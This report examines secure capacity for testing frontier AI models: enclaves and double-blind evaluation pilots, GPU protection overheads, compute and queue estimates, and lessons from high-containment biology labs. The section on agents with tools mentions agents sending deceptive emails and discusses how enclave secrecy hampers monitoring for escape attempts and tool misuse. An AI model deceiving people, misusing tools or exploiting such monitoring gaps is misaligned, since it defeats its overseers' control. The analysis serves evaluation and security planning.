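Most outside evaluators have nowhere secure to keep a model that attackers want to steal. A secure enclave offers a way around this because the chip, rather than the building, protects the model. Google and Microsoft already rent out servers with enclaves, so in principle a developer could send its weights to a rented server instead of waiting for somebody to build a secure site.

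### How the protection works

Encryption normally protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the data before working on it. Anyone who controls the machine can then copy a running model's weights from its memory. An enclave protects against this by keeping the memory encrypted while the model runs.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a processor. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the chips' public keys, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops, so any encrypted data left behind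 is useless.

Before sending its weights, the developer needs to know what software is in the enclave. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the program that runs the model, the system computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these hashes to produce the attestation. The developer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved. The developer also supplies a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. If these checks pass, the developer releases the weights, or the key that decrypts them, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

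An attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, so an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the hashes. Whoever prepares the software has to remove such features and block or tightly limit outgoing messages. Outsiders can best check this if the source code is public and everyone who compiles it gets the same hash.

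Large models run mainly on AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's graphics chips, so the protection has to extend to them. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs say this can be done by building the protection into the accelerator or by connecting the accelerator to an enclave on the processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's recent chips have built-in protection but still need a compatible Intel or AMD processor. The processor and the accelerator agree on a key and encrypt the data sent between them. The accelerator has its own signing key and must pass attestation before it runs a customer's programs. NVIDIA also prevents the small controllers used for remote maintenance from reaching customers' data, which addresses one of the gaps that the Foundation for American Innovation found in ordinary data-centre standards.

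### A test in which both sides keep secrets

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. Questions the developer sees may end up in the training data of its next model, which could then score well without being any more capable. Evaluators who send questions through the developer's usual interface have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them.

An enclave can protect both the weights and the questions if the two sides agree on the software inside it. The procedure that Trask and colleagues call a double-blind evaluation uses PySyft, a program from the non-profit organisation OpenMined:

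1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code. Each can share a fake version of its material, so that the other can write code that works with it.
2. One party rents a server and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it independently.
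4. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions, along with their code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party the two have chosen, and shuts down.

The fifth step is difficult when the code contains trade secrets. A developer may want to hide how its model is built, but a hidden program could copy the evaluator's questions and send them out. The proposed solution is to let the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. If none of the functions can send data out, the evaluator can accept the program without reading all of it.

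### What the pilots tested

In 2024 OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tried out the idea on a very small scale. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used an NVIDIA H100 accelerator on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, stood in for a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

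OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot's main shortcoming was having no real secrets to protect. A second round tested a model with secret weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the round on Google's behalf on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested the model with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence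 about the procedure but not about the model.

The pilot also fell short of the full design in three ways. Google's engineers could not run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, but an enclave is meant to make trust in the host unnecessary, and in this pilot Google was the host, the model's developer and the provider of the attestation service.

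This arrangement also made the pilot an easier test of weight protection than an emergency would be, because Gemini's weights never left Google's cloud. The 2024 pilot used another company's cloud, but with weights that anyone could download. Neither pilot involved a developer putting secret weights on an outsider's machine, which a reserve of rented chips would require.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a third project, which used enclaves to prove a test result to the public. The enclave publishes a signed record linking the score to hashes of the model and the test. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one evaluators tested. This would make it harder for a developer to submit a harmless model for testing and release a different one.

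The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. In an Amazon enclave that could use only ordinary processors, it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The enclave caused little of this difference, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 without it. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent in the enclave, and the uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on the graphics chip. An evaluator who has to compress a model to fit it into an enclave may therefore underestimate its abilities.

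### The cost in speed

Recent accelerators have largely removed this obstacle. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives similar figures for the newer B300. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but Asad and Grunseid published their settings in enough detail for others to repeat their measurements.

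| Measured in 2026 by | Hardware | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Answering, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Answering, adapted software | Usually about 1% or less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four linked B200s | Long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight linked B200s | Long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight linked B200s | Short answers | About 14% |
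| Asad and Grunseid | Eight linked B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Answering, a model with 397 billion weights | 1–7.5% |

The calculations run at almost full speed, and nearly all the delay comes from communication between the processor and the accelerator. Each instruction the processor sends takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection switched on. One widely used program sends about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. The model therefore produces a third less text in the same time. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay.

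Linked chips also have to encrypt the data they exchange, which slows the links by 10 to 18 percent. The effect on a test depends on how often the chips wait for each other. Reading a question takes more communication than writing the answer, so tests with short answers slow down most. These include multiple-choice tests, which need so little computing that the delay hardly matters. Loading the weights is also slower, and at the measured rates, filling the memory of one B200 would take about 52 seconds instead of four.

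A loss of 3 percent is small compared with the roughly 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI's monitoring uses. A planner can practically ignore it if engineers have adapted the software beforehand. If they started with standard software during an emergency, they could lose a third of the reserve until they fixed the software.

### Where the hardware falls short

These measurements are for models that fit on one server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one protected environment can contain at most eight accelerators on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Eight B200s have just under 1.5 terabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights would fit at 8 bits per weight, but one with three trillion would not fit even at 4 bits.

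Larger models need several servers, and enclave protection blocks the usual fast route for data between them, so the data has to go through each server's processor instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. On the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, even the links between accelerators in the same server are unencrypted. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system, now in full production, extends the protection across a rack of 72 accelerators. That should be enough for much larger models, but independent measurements would be more useful to a planner than the specification.

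Physical attacks are a more serious problem, because the operators of a rented data centre can touch the machines. NVIDIA's protection covers "basic" physical attacks, such as attaching a device to intercept data passing between chips, but excludes "sophisticated" ones. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes three attacks from 2025 that cast doubt on the security of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel enclaves. Somebody who extracted a chip's secret keys could forge its signatures, and a developer might then be tricked into sending model weights to a fake enclave. An attestation also contains no information about who has physical access to the machine.

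The SL5 standard therefore calls for more protection than current chips provide. Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over the host computer or is tampering with the hardware. They note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave in the host processor, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's product could also expose the accelerator. They would prefer an accelerator that controls its own memory and can block the host's access.

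They also warn that current chips cannot prevent someone from combining permitted operations to leak data. This is a problem for the approved lists in double-blind tests, because functions that are harmless individually could be combined into a harmful program. One remedy would be to approve larger blocks of code and verify that they cannot leak data in combination. Another is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that does not require trusting the processor. New security features take years to reach commercial chips, so buyers have to ask manufacturers for them long before an emergency.

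Outside experts cannot fully examine the present design either. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, call NVIDIA's system a major step forward, but found that it encrypts the content of some messages between processor and accelerator but not all the information about them. Much of the system is closed-source and layered on older components, which makes its guarantees harder to verify. Nobody has shown that the unencrypted information is enough to steal a model, but the system still lacks the strong evidence that high assurance requires.

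### An agent with tools

An enclave does not control a model's output, so AISI's agents could still have sent their deceptive emails in July if they had been running inside one. Schnabl and colleagues put a separate sandbox inside their enclave to stop malicious code from interfering with the rest of the software. An agent test in an enclave would likewise need a testbed.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might help contain a model. They suggest that if the model tried to change its weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so catching a later change would require repeated checks. If an agent misused a permitted tool, the software wouldn't change and the hash would still match.

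Secrecy also makes an agent harder to supervise. In a double-blind test, neither the developer nor the cloud company can read the agent's reasoning for signs of an escape. A monitor would have to run inside the enclave as code that both sides had approved, and it would need a way to raise an alarm without revealing the test questions.

The host can still cut the power, which NVIDIA's threat model does not cover. This is a drawback for ordinary customers, but in a dangerous test it lets staff stop a model they cannot inspect. Resetting the accelerator also destroys its temporary keys.

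### What enclaves could add to the supply

Enclaves could be most useful to evaluators who lack a secure site. A small organisation or a foreign government's institute could put secret questions to a secret model without storing readable weights. It could also run approved programs that examine the model's inner workings, although exploratory research would be slow if both sides had to review every change. In the 2024 pilot, people needed nearly 27 minutes to prepare and approve one computation. At that pace, 20 changes would take about nine hours.

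Commercial servers with enclaves could also provide reserve capacity for tests in which the model only answers questions. They would suit a model that criminals or a dishonest employee of the cloud company might try to steal. A model that a hostile state made a top priority would still need guards, shielding and vetted staff, because the state could attempt the physical attacks that NVIDIA excludes. The enclave would then be an extra layer of defence within a dedicated facility.

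Rented chips would have done little to shorten the pauses of 2026, because OpenAI and AISI lacked safe test environments rather than processors. A government could not use an enclave to test a model without the developer's consent, because the developer decides whether to release the key to the weights.

Even a willing developer would need to prepare. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing speed, were the main bottleneck. Developers, evaluators and cloud companies could sign the agreements in advance, approve a standard set of test software and rehearse with a model already on sale. The rehearsal should take place on another company's cloud, because the Gemini pilot did not try that.

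## How much capacity would an emergency need, and what would run out first?

The computing that a dangerous-capability evaluation takes depends on how often an agent attempts its tasks, how long each attempt lasts and how fast the chips run the model. As an illustration, suppose that evaluators want 10,000 runs, perhaps 500 tasks with 20 attempts at each, and that an average run takes 10 million tokens. That makes 100 billion tokens. Suppose also that one rack, a cabinet that holds 72 chips in NVIDIA's current systems, processes 20,000 tokens a second. The rack would need 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Two racks could finish in 29 days, just inside a 30-day deadline, and adding 20 percent for monitoring makes it three. In general:

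racks = runs × tokens per run × 1.2 ÷ (tokens per second per rack × seconds available), rounded up

The repeated attempts matter because someone with stolen weights can keep trying. If an agent succeeds at an attack 5 percent of the time, evaluators who run the task five times have a 23 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With 20 attempts, the chance is 64 percent.

### How long is a run?

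Published benchmarks often use far fewer than 10 million tokens per run. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, used about 150 million tokens to run each model roughly 1,000 times, or about 150,000 per run. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, used about 51,000 per run. At 150,000 tokens per run, the sample rack could finish all 10,000 runs in less than a day.

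Those tasks are short, whereas an attack on a whole computer network can take hundreds of steps. At each step, an agent normally rereads everything that has happened so far. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in a benchmark of coding and business sessions, the median amount of text an agent read per response grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. If the growth is steady, the agent has read 10 million tokens in total after about 140 responses and 35 million after 300. So 10 million tokens is a reasonable figure for a long run.

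However, most of this reading is repetition. About 97 percent of the tokens in CFAgentBench were input, and a server can store the results of earlier reading instead of repeating the work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's price for stored text as a tenth of its normal input price. A planner needs to know whether a token count includes rereading, because including it can raise the count more than thirtyfold.

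### How fast is a rack?

The sample speed of 20,000 tokens a second is close to a result that NVIDIA published in April for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, which works out at about 19,500 tokens a second on a rack of GB300 chips. On the same type of chip, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ran 36 times faster. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, while DeepSeek-R1 uses only some of its weights. For a model built like Llama, doubling the number of weights roughly halves the speed, so a test needs about twice as many racks. A model built like DeepSeek-R1 can grow with a smaller loss of speed if each token still uses about the same number of weights.

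Both results come from models answering separate questions, but agents are harder to run because of their long histories. In a November benchmark of agents using Kimi K3, 48 GB300 chips produced only 2,210 tokens a second. The provisional result for 32 of NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips was 41,414. The table scales both figures to a rack of 72 chips.

| Case | Total tokens | Tokens per second per rack | Days on one rack | Racks for 30 days, with monitoring |
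|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample inputs | 100 billion | 20,000 | 58 | 3 |
| Model that runs at half the speed | 100 billion | 10,000 | 116 | 5 |
| Runs ten times as long | 1 trillion | 20,000 | 579 | 24 |
| Runs of 150,000 tokens | 1.5 billion | 20,000 | Under 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 | 100 billion | 707,000 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 agents on GB300 | 100 billion | 3,300 | 349 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 agents on Vera Rubin | 100 billion | 93,000 | 12 | 1 |

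The estimate of 14 racks for Kimi K3 is pessimistic. The Kimi K3 speeds count only the text that the model writes, although the chips also had to read long histories to write it. If the model reads 97 percent of the 100 billion tokens, it has to write only 3 billion, which one GB300 rack could do in under 11 days. The GB300 system also handled only 48 requests at once to keep replies fast. Evaluators can accept slower replies and run more agents at once.

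Even 14 racks hold only 1,008 chips, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 of an older type. Extra racks let evaluators run more agents at once but don't make a single agent finish sooner. At 50 tokens a second, an agent that had to write 100 million tokens would need about 23 days, however many racks were available.

### What do the runs cost?

The sample evaluation would cost about $560,000 at the list prices for Claude Opus 4.7 if the server processed all the input from scratch, and about $124,000 if it could reuse stored text throughout. For comparison, IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year.

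Measured costs vary just as widely. In *Frontier3DBench* (2026), where agents build three-dimensional objects and scenes, the average task cost $0.27 with the cheapest model and $21.17 with Anthropic's Opus, so 10,000 runs would cost between $2,700 and $212,000. Opus also scored lower than a model that cost about $1 per task, so a planner can't predict the cost of a test from the model's ability. The longer simulations in *FutureSim* (2026) cost about $50 per run with one relatively cheap model and $150 with another. At those rates, 10,000 runs would cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and frontier models would cost more.

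These costs already limit researchers outside government. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) skipped one combination of model and benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000, although the cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation. These are all ordinary benchmarks, and dangerous-capability evaluations may need longer runs. But a government facing an emergency could afford even the highest of these sums.

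### Waiting for a free site

Computing time is only part of the delay if another model is already in the facility. Suppose a site tests one model at a time, each test takes 30 days and models arrive at random. Let *u* be the share of time that the site is in use. A model that finds the site free starts at once. One that finds it busy waits for the current test to end, which takes 15 days on average, and then for any models ahead of it in the queue. The longer the mean wait *W*, the more models are in the queue, and their tests add *u* × *W* to the wait of each new arrival. So:

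*W* = *u* × 15 days + *u* × *W*, which gives *W* = *u* ÷ (2(1 − *u*)) × 30 days

| Share of time in use | Models tested per year | Mean wait | Mean time from arrival to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 5 days | 35 days |
| 50% | 6 | 15 days | 45 days |
| 67% | 8 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 80% | 10 | 60 days | 90 days |
| 90% | 11 | 135 days | 165 days |

The wait more than quadruples when the number of models rises from eight a year to 11. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or about ten a year. Most of them probably needed neither 30 days nor a highly secure site, but if they had all needed both, a single site would have been in use about 80 percent of the time.

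Waits also vary widely around the mean. At 80 percent use, one model in five starts immediately, and the others wait 75 days on average.

Real releases probably cluster rather than arrive at random, because competitors watch each other and often buy the same new chips. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". An emergency could also create a cluster, since a dangerous ability in one company's model would be a reason to test its competitors' models at once. Suppose a site tests only four models a year, for 30 days each. If they arrive at random, the mean wait is about seven days. If all four arrive on the same day, they wait 0, 30, 60 and 90 days, an average of 45, even though the site is empty for two thirds of the year.

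If ten models a year arrived at random, adding a second site that shared a queue with the first would cut the mean wait from 60 days to about three. Each site would then be idle about 60 percent of the time. Testing can start at once only if a site is empty when a model arrives, so this idle time is necessary, though a budget office might see it as waste.

### How much time is there?

A 30-day test fits into the 30-day access window of Executive Order 14409 only if it starts on the first day and no time is needed afterward to check the results. If evaluators spent five days setting up and ten days reading results and repeating doubtful runs, they would have 15 days for the main runs. The sample evaluation would then need five racks instead of three, and there would be no time to wait in a queue.

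A proposal in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, may give evaluators a longer window. It calls for a legal limit on how fast AI can improve AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Amodei intends the wait to slow research, but evaluators could also use it for testing. A single site could then take about eight models a year if the average time from arrival to result were 60 days, or about ten if it were 90. Many models would still miss the deadline, because these are averages.

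Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days. The sample evaluation would fit within that time on five racks, but only if evaluators prepared beforehand and analyzed the results afterwards.

Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed it by about 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were not longer because companies continued their research with the previous AI model. If that is right, giving evaluators two months would slow a company much less than completely halting its research each time.

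### Which input would run out first?

Chips are unlikely to run out, since an evaluation takes a few racks and developers have many more. The other inputs are harder to replace.

| Input | Evidence of a shortage | Fastest way to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Little at this scale | Take them from other work |
| Secure rooms | No public evidence that a government site has held an unreleased frontier model's weights | Adapt a guarded room that has enough power and cooling |
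| Cleared staff | CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 30 to 40 people | Borrow people who already have clearances |
| Realistic test environments | AISI needed about nine weeks to resume most of its work | Adapt an environment that another evaluator has built |
| Valid tests | Frontier agents defeat many existing cyber exercises | Repair old tests and write harder ones |
| Authority to obtain the model | Access in the United States is voluntary | Agree on access before an emergency |

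The first constraint a government would face is its authority to obtain the model, because it can't use a secure facility to test a model it doesn't have. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. This shows that the government can get a model switched off quickly, but cutting off customers does not give evaluators a copy of the weights or a helpful-only version.

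"Embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could avoid some of this delay. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has begun working with them. They don't need to move the model, but they have to rely on the developer's own security and containment.

There is a good argument that buildings are not the bottleneck once evaluators have the model, because the evaluators need little equipment. Three racks fit in one room, and the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors already have secure facilities. In its budget of $84 million a year for a fully equipped CAISI, IFP sets computing at only 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $6 million. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, enough for about 70 people at $350,000 each, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and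 following the field, enough for about 40.

The people are necessary because a score alone can mislead. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Suppose each run leaves 300 pages and an evaluator reads a page in two minutes. Reading 1 percent of the 10,000 runs would take 1,000 hours, or two weeks' work for 12 or 13 people. Testing a second model in the same two weeks would require another 12 or 13 people.

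A very secure room needs even more people. The SL5 standard's two-person rule requires two people on duty for all 168 hours of the week. That takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week each, not counting the evaluators.

Good tests are scarce too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that agents often ran into bugs in the benchmarks or in the software around them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases on undefended networks, depending on the setting, and in 0 to 55 percent when another AI agent defended the network. A test on an undefended network may therefore exaggerate what a model could do to a well-guarded target. It may also be too easy to show which of two strong models is more dangerous. Adding an AI defender makes the test more realistic, but the defender also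 needs chips.

These results count against IFP's expectation that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. The cyber ranges especially may need harder opponents with each new generation of models. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues more broadly that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, offers this as an opinion rather than a measurement.

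### Can people and methods move faster than buildings?

A shortage of staff or tests is serious, but an organisation can start to ease it within weeks. Constantin reports that Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical employees from making its models more capable to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following in November. A government can borrow experts from other agencies and from universities. IFP considers such loans "piecemeal" and too small to sustain even a limited CAISI, but an emergency might last only two months.

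Some test methods can improve just as fast. *Automated Benchmark Auditing* used an AI model to look for faulty tasks and estimated that checking a 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the early steps of a run whether an agent will succeed, and stops the run when confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three benchmarks, this saved many steps and tokens while largely preserving the agents' success rates and rankings. Stopping early is riskier in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a rare late success may be the most important result, so evaluators should let at least some of the runs predicted to fail continue.

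Shorter tests also reduce the queue. If a site that receives ten models a year cut each test from 30 days to 15, the mean wait would fall from 60 days to five. That is almost as large a reduction as a second site would bring, and it requires no construction.

Borrowed people and quick repairs have limits. Anthropic's engineers can't independently evaluate Anthropic's models, and few could enter a classified site without a clearance that takes too long to get. An automated audit can find a question with a wrong answer, but it can't show that success in a simulation predicts success in a real attack. AISI's nine-week rebuild shows that repairing methods can be slow even when the staff and computers are already there.

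Which shortage comes first therefore depends on where the weights are. If they stay with a developer that cooperates, safe test environments and the people to check them would probably run out first, as they did in July 2026. If the weights have to move, perhaps because the developer's site is no longer trustworthy, the first shortage would probably be of secure rooms that can run the model. At the power levels in NVIDIA's November benchmark, three GB300 racks would need about 270 kilowatts and three Vera Rubin racks about 680, far more than a secure office normally supplies. The research centres that might have such a room work under agreements that restrict outside work, so the Defense Department would have to assign them the task. If no suitable room existed, a government would have nowhere to put the model before a 30-day or even a 90-day deadline, however many evaluators it borrowed.

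## What does the history of high-containment biology laboratories show?

For about half a century, governments have had to provide scarce, secure laboratories for research on dangerous viruses and bacteria. The record shows what these laboratories cost, how long they took to open and why some closed. It is discouraging about speed, because some laboratories went unused for years after they were built.

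### Four biosafety levels

Microbiologists sort pathogens into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Risk Group 1 contains microbes that do not make healthy adults ill. Risk Group 4 contains microbes, such as the Ebola virus, that are likely to cause serious or fatal disease and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* that the biosafety level depends on both the microbe's risk group and what the laboratory's staff will do with it. Growing a large quantity of a virus, for example, is riskier than testing a swab for it.

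BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories control who may enter and need only limited protective equipment. BSL-3 adds self-closing double doors, lower air pressure than outside, so air leaks in rather than out, and fine filters on the exhaust. BSL-4 rooms must always be airtight, and BSL-3 rooms must be in some circumstances, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility’s Design* (2026). In most BSL-4 laboratories, people wear full-body suits with their own air supply, but in a few they work through gloves in sealed cabinets.

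Choosing the containment level based on the procedure would also suit AI testing. A model that can run commands on a network needs much stronger containment than the same model answering written questions, although its weights need the same protection in both tests.

### How many BSL-4 laboratories are there?

King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation, three under construction and 15 planned, in 27 countries altogether.

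| Region | Operating | Under construction | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| North America | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Asia | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South America | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four laboratories in Oceania are in Australia, and the two working ones in Africa are in Gabon and South Africa. India had two and planned four more.

Other counts differ widely. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a survey that identified 110 BSL-4 facilities in 34 countries, while the World Health Organization reported 43. The same survey found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. Countries define maximum containment differently, some counts include unfinished laboratories, and there is no comprehensive international register. The King's College researchers contacted laboratories directly and had outside experts review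 their list, so their figure is probably the most reliable for early 2023, but it is now almost four years old.

These counts don't measure how many laboratories are working on a given day. "Operating" means that a laboratory has opened, but it may since have suspended research or filled its rooms with other projects. Many are also small. Of the 46 laboratories whose size King's College could establish, 22 had less than 200 square metres, about the area of a singles tennis court, and only nine had more than 1,000. Just 15 could work with infected animals, eight of them in the United States. In an emergency that required animal experiments, at most 15 laboratories could therefore have helped, and fewer if some had suspended research or had no free rooms.

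### Boston waited ten years after completion

Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL) faced opposition before it was built. In February 2006, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of it, gave final approval for a seven-storey, $178 million laboratory in a poor and densely populated part of the city. Construction began in March, and residents sued in May to stop the funding. The university and NIH then agreed to a second, much broader environmental review (Miller, *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*). In October, a federal judge allowed construction to continue at least until that review was complete. At the time, the university expected to open the laboratory in autumn 2008 (Jahnke 2006, *Court ruling says Biosafety lab construction may continue*).

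The builders finished in 2008, by which time federal funding had reached $200 million, but the building remained mostly empty. The city did not approve even BSL-2 work until March 2012, according to When and Where in Boston's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) approved BSL-4 research in December 2016, after more than two years of review, according to Boston University. The Boston Public Health Commission gave the last approval on 6 December 2017. By then the project had collected more than 50 permits and approvals from federal, state and city agencies, according to The Boston Globe's *Research On the World’s Deadliest Microbes will soon begin* (2017).

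The Globe expected BSL-4 work to start within a month or two, but it took eight months. Boston University's *Ebola Research Begins at NEIDL* describes the arrival of the first Ebola and Marburg viruses in August 2018, a decade after the building was completed. The lawsuits all failed and never stopped construction, but the reviews and hearings that accompanied them lasted far longer than construction did.

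### Kansas has a finished building that it cannot fully use

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, should become the first American laboratory able to hold cattle and other large animals at BSL-4. The project began with a presidential directive in 2004. The Department of Homeland Security chose the site in 2009, and a group of Texas research facilities promptly sued to move the project to San Antonio, because a tornado had struck Manhattan the year before. The Los Angeles Times' *Biodefense labs make bad neighbors, residents say* put the cost at $523 million at the time. Work on the laboratory itself lasted from 2015 to 2022, and the final budget was $1.25 billion.

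In an account published by HDIAC, a Defense Department information service, Homeland Security says it completed the project within that budget, 17 years after initial planning. Yet in July 2026 the laboratory was still working only at BSL-1 and BSL-2.

Homeland Security and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) had not agreed on what counted as finishing the laboratory. Under a 2019 agreement, Homeland Security would build and commission it, and USDA would then run it. Commissioning means testing that systems such as ventilation work as intended. The agreement did not specify whether the commissioning had to satisfy the Federal Select Agent Program, which must register a laboratory before it can handle the most dangerous pathogens. Homeland Security declared its part complete in July 2023. Reviewers hired by USDA found no major fault in the design, but they found five failures, 117 inconclusive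 items and 57 missing items in the commissioning records.

USDA took over the building anyway in February 2024 because its officials thought owning it was the quickest way to fix it, but they did not know how much needed fixing. By September 2025, a new contractor's list of problems had 115 entries, many of them affecting hundreds of places in the building. Sixteen could have caused the laboratory to fail its inspection, including faults in the air supply, the air pressure and the seals around rooms.

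The USDA Office of Inspector General put the extra cost so far at $75.8 million. Of this, $40.5 million went to repairs and new commissioning, and $35.3 million went to operating high-containment space that researchers could not use as intended. USDA expected registration for BSL-3 work in spring 2027 and had set no date for BSL-4.

Official forecasts had been much more optimistic. In 2020 USDA told Congress that the laboratory would be fully operational in fiscal year 2025. The agriculture secretary told senators in April 2024 that it would be "significantly operational" by the end of that year, according to Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026). In 2025, before the Kansas laboratory was ready, USDA stopped research at Plum Island, the old laboratory it is supposed to replace, though diagnostic work continues there.

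### Which delays would an AI facility share?

| Cause of delay | Boston | Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | About two years, from 2006 to 2008 | Seven years for the laboratory, from 2015 to 2022 |
| Litigation and opposition | Failed lawsuits, hearings and repeated risk assessments over more than a decade | A 2009 lawsuit over the site, which stayed in Kansas |
| Licensing | More than two years at the CDC, then one at the city | BSL-3 registration expected five years after construction ended |
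| Staffing | New safety officers and specially trained researchers before work began | About 150 people still to hire in 2026 |

These causes overlap, so their durations cannot simply be added up. Staffing seems to have been the least serious, but it still mattered. Chilson (2026), in *Manhattan’s $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says*, reports that the Kansas laboratory planned to grow to about 400 employees and had needed an exemption from a federal hiring freeze. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had to create a training programme for users after it established China's first BSL-4 laboratory, as Xia, Huang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China*.

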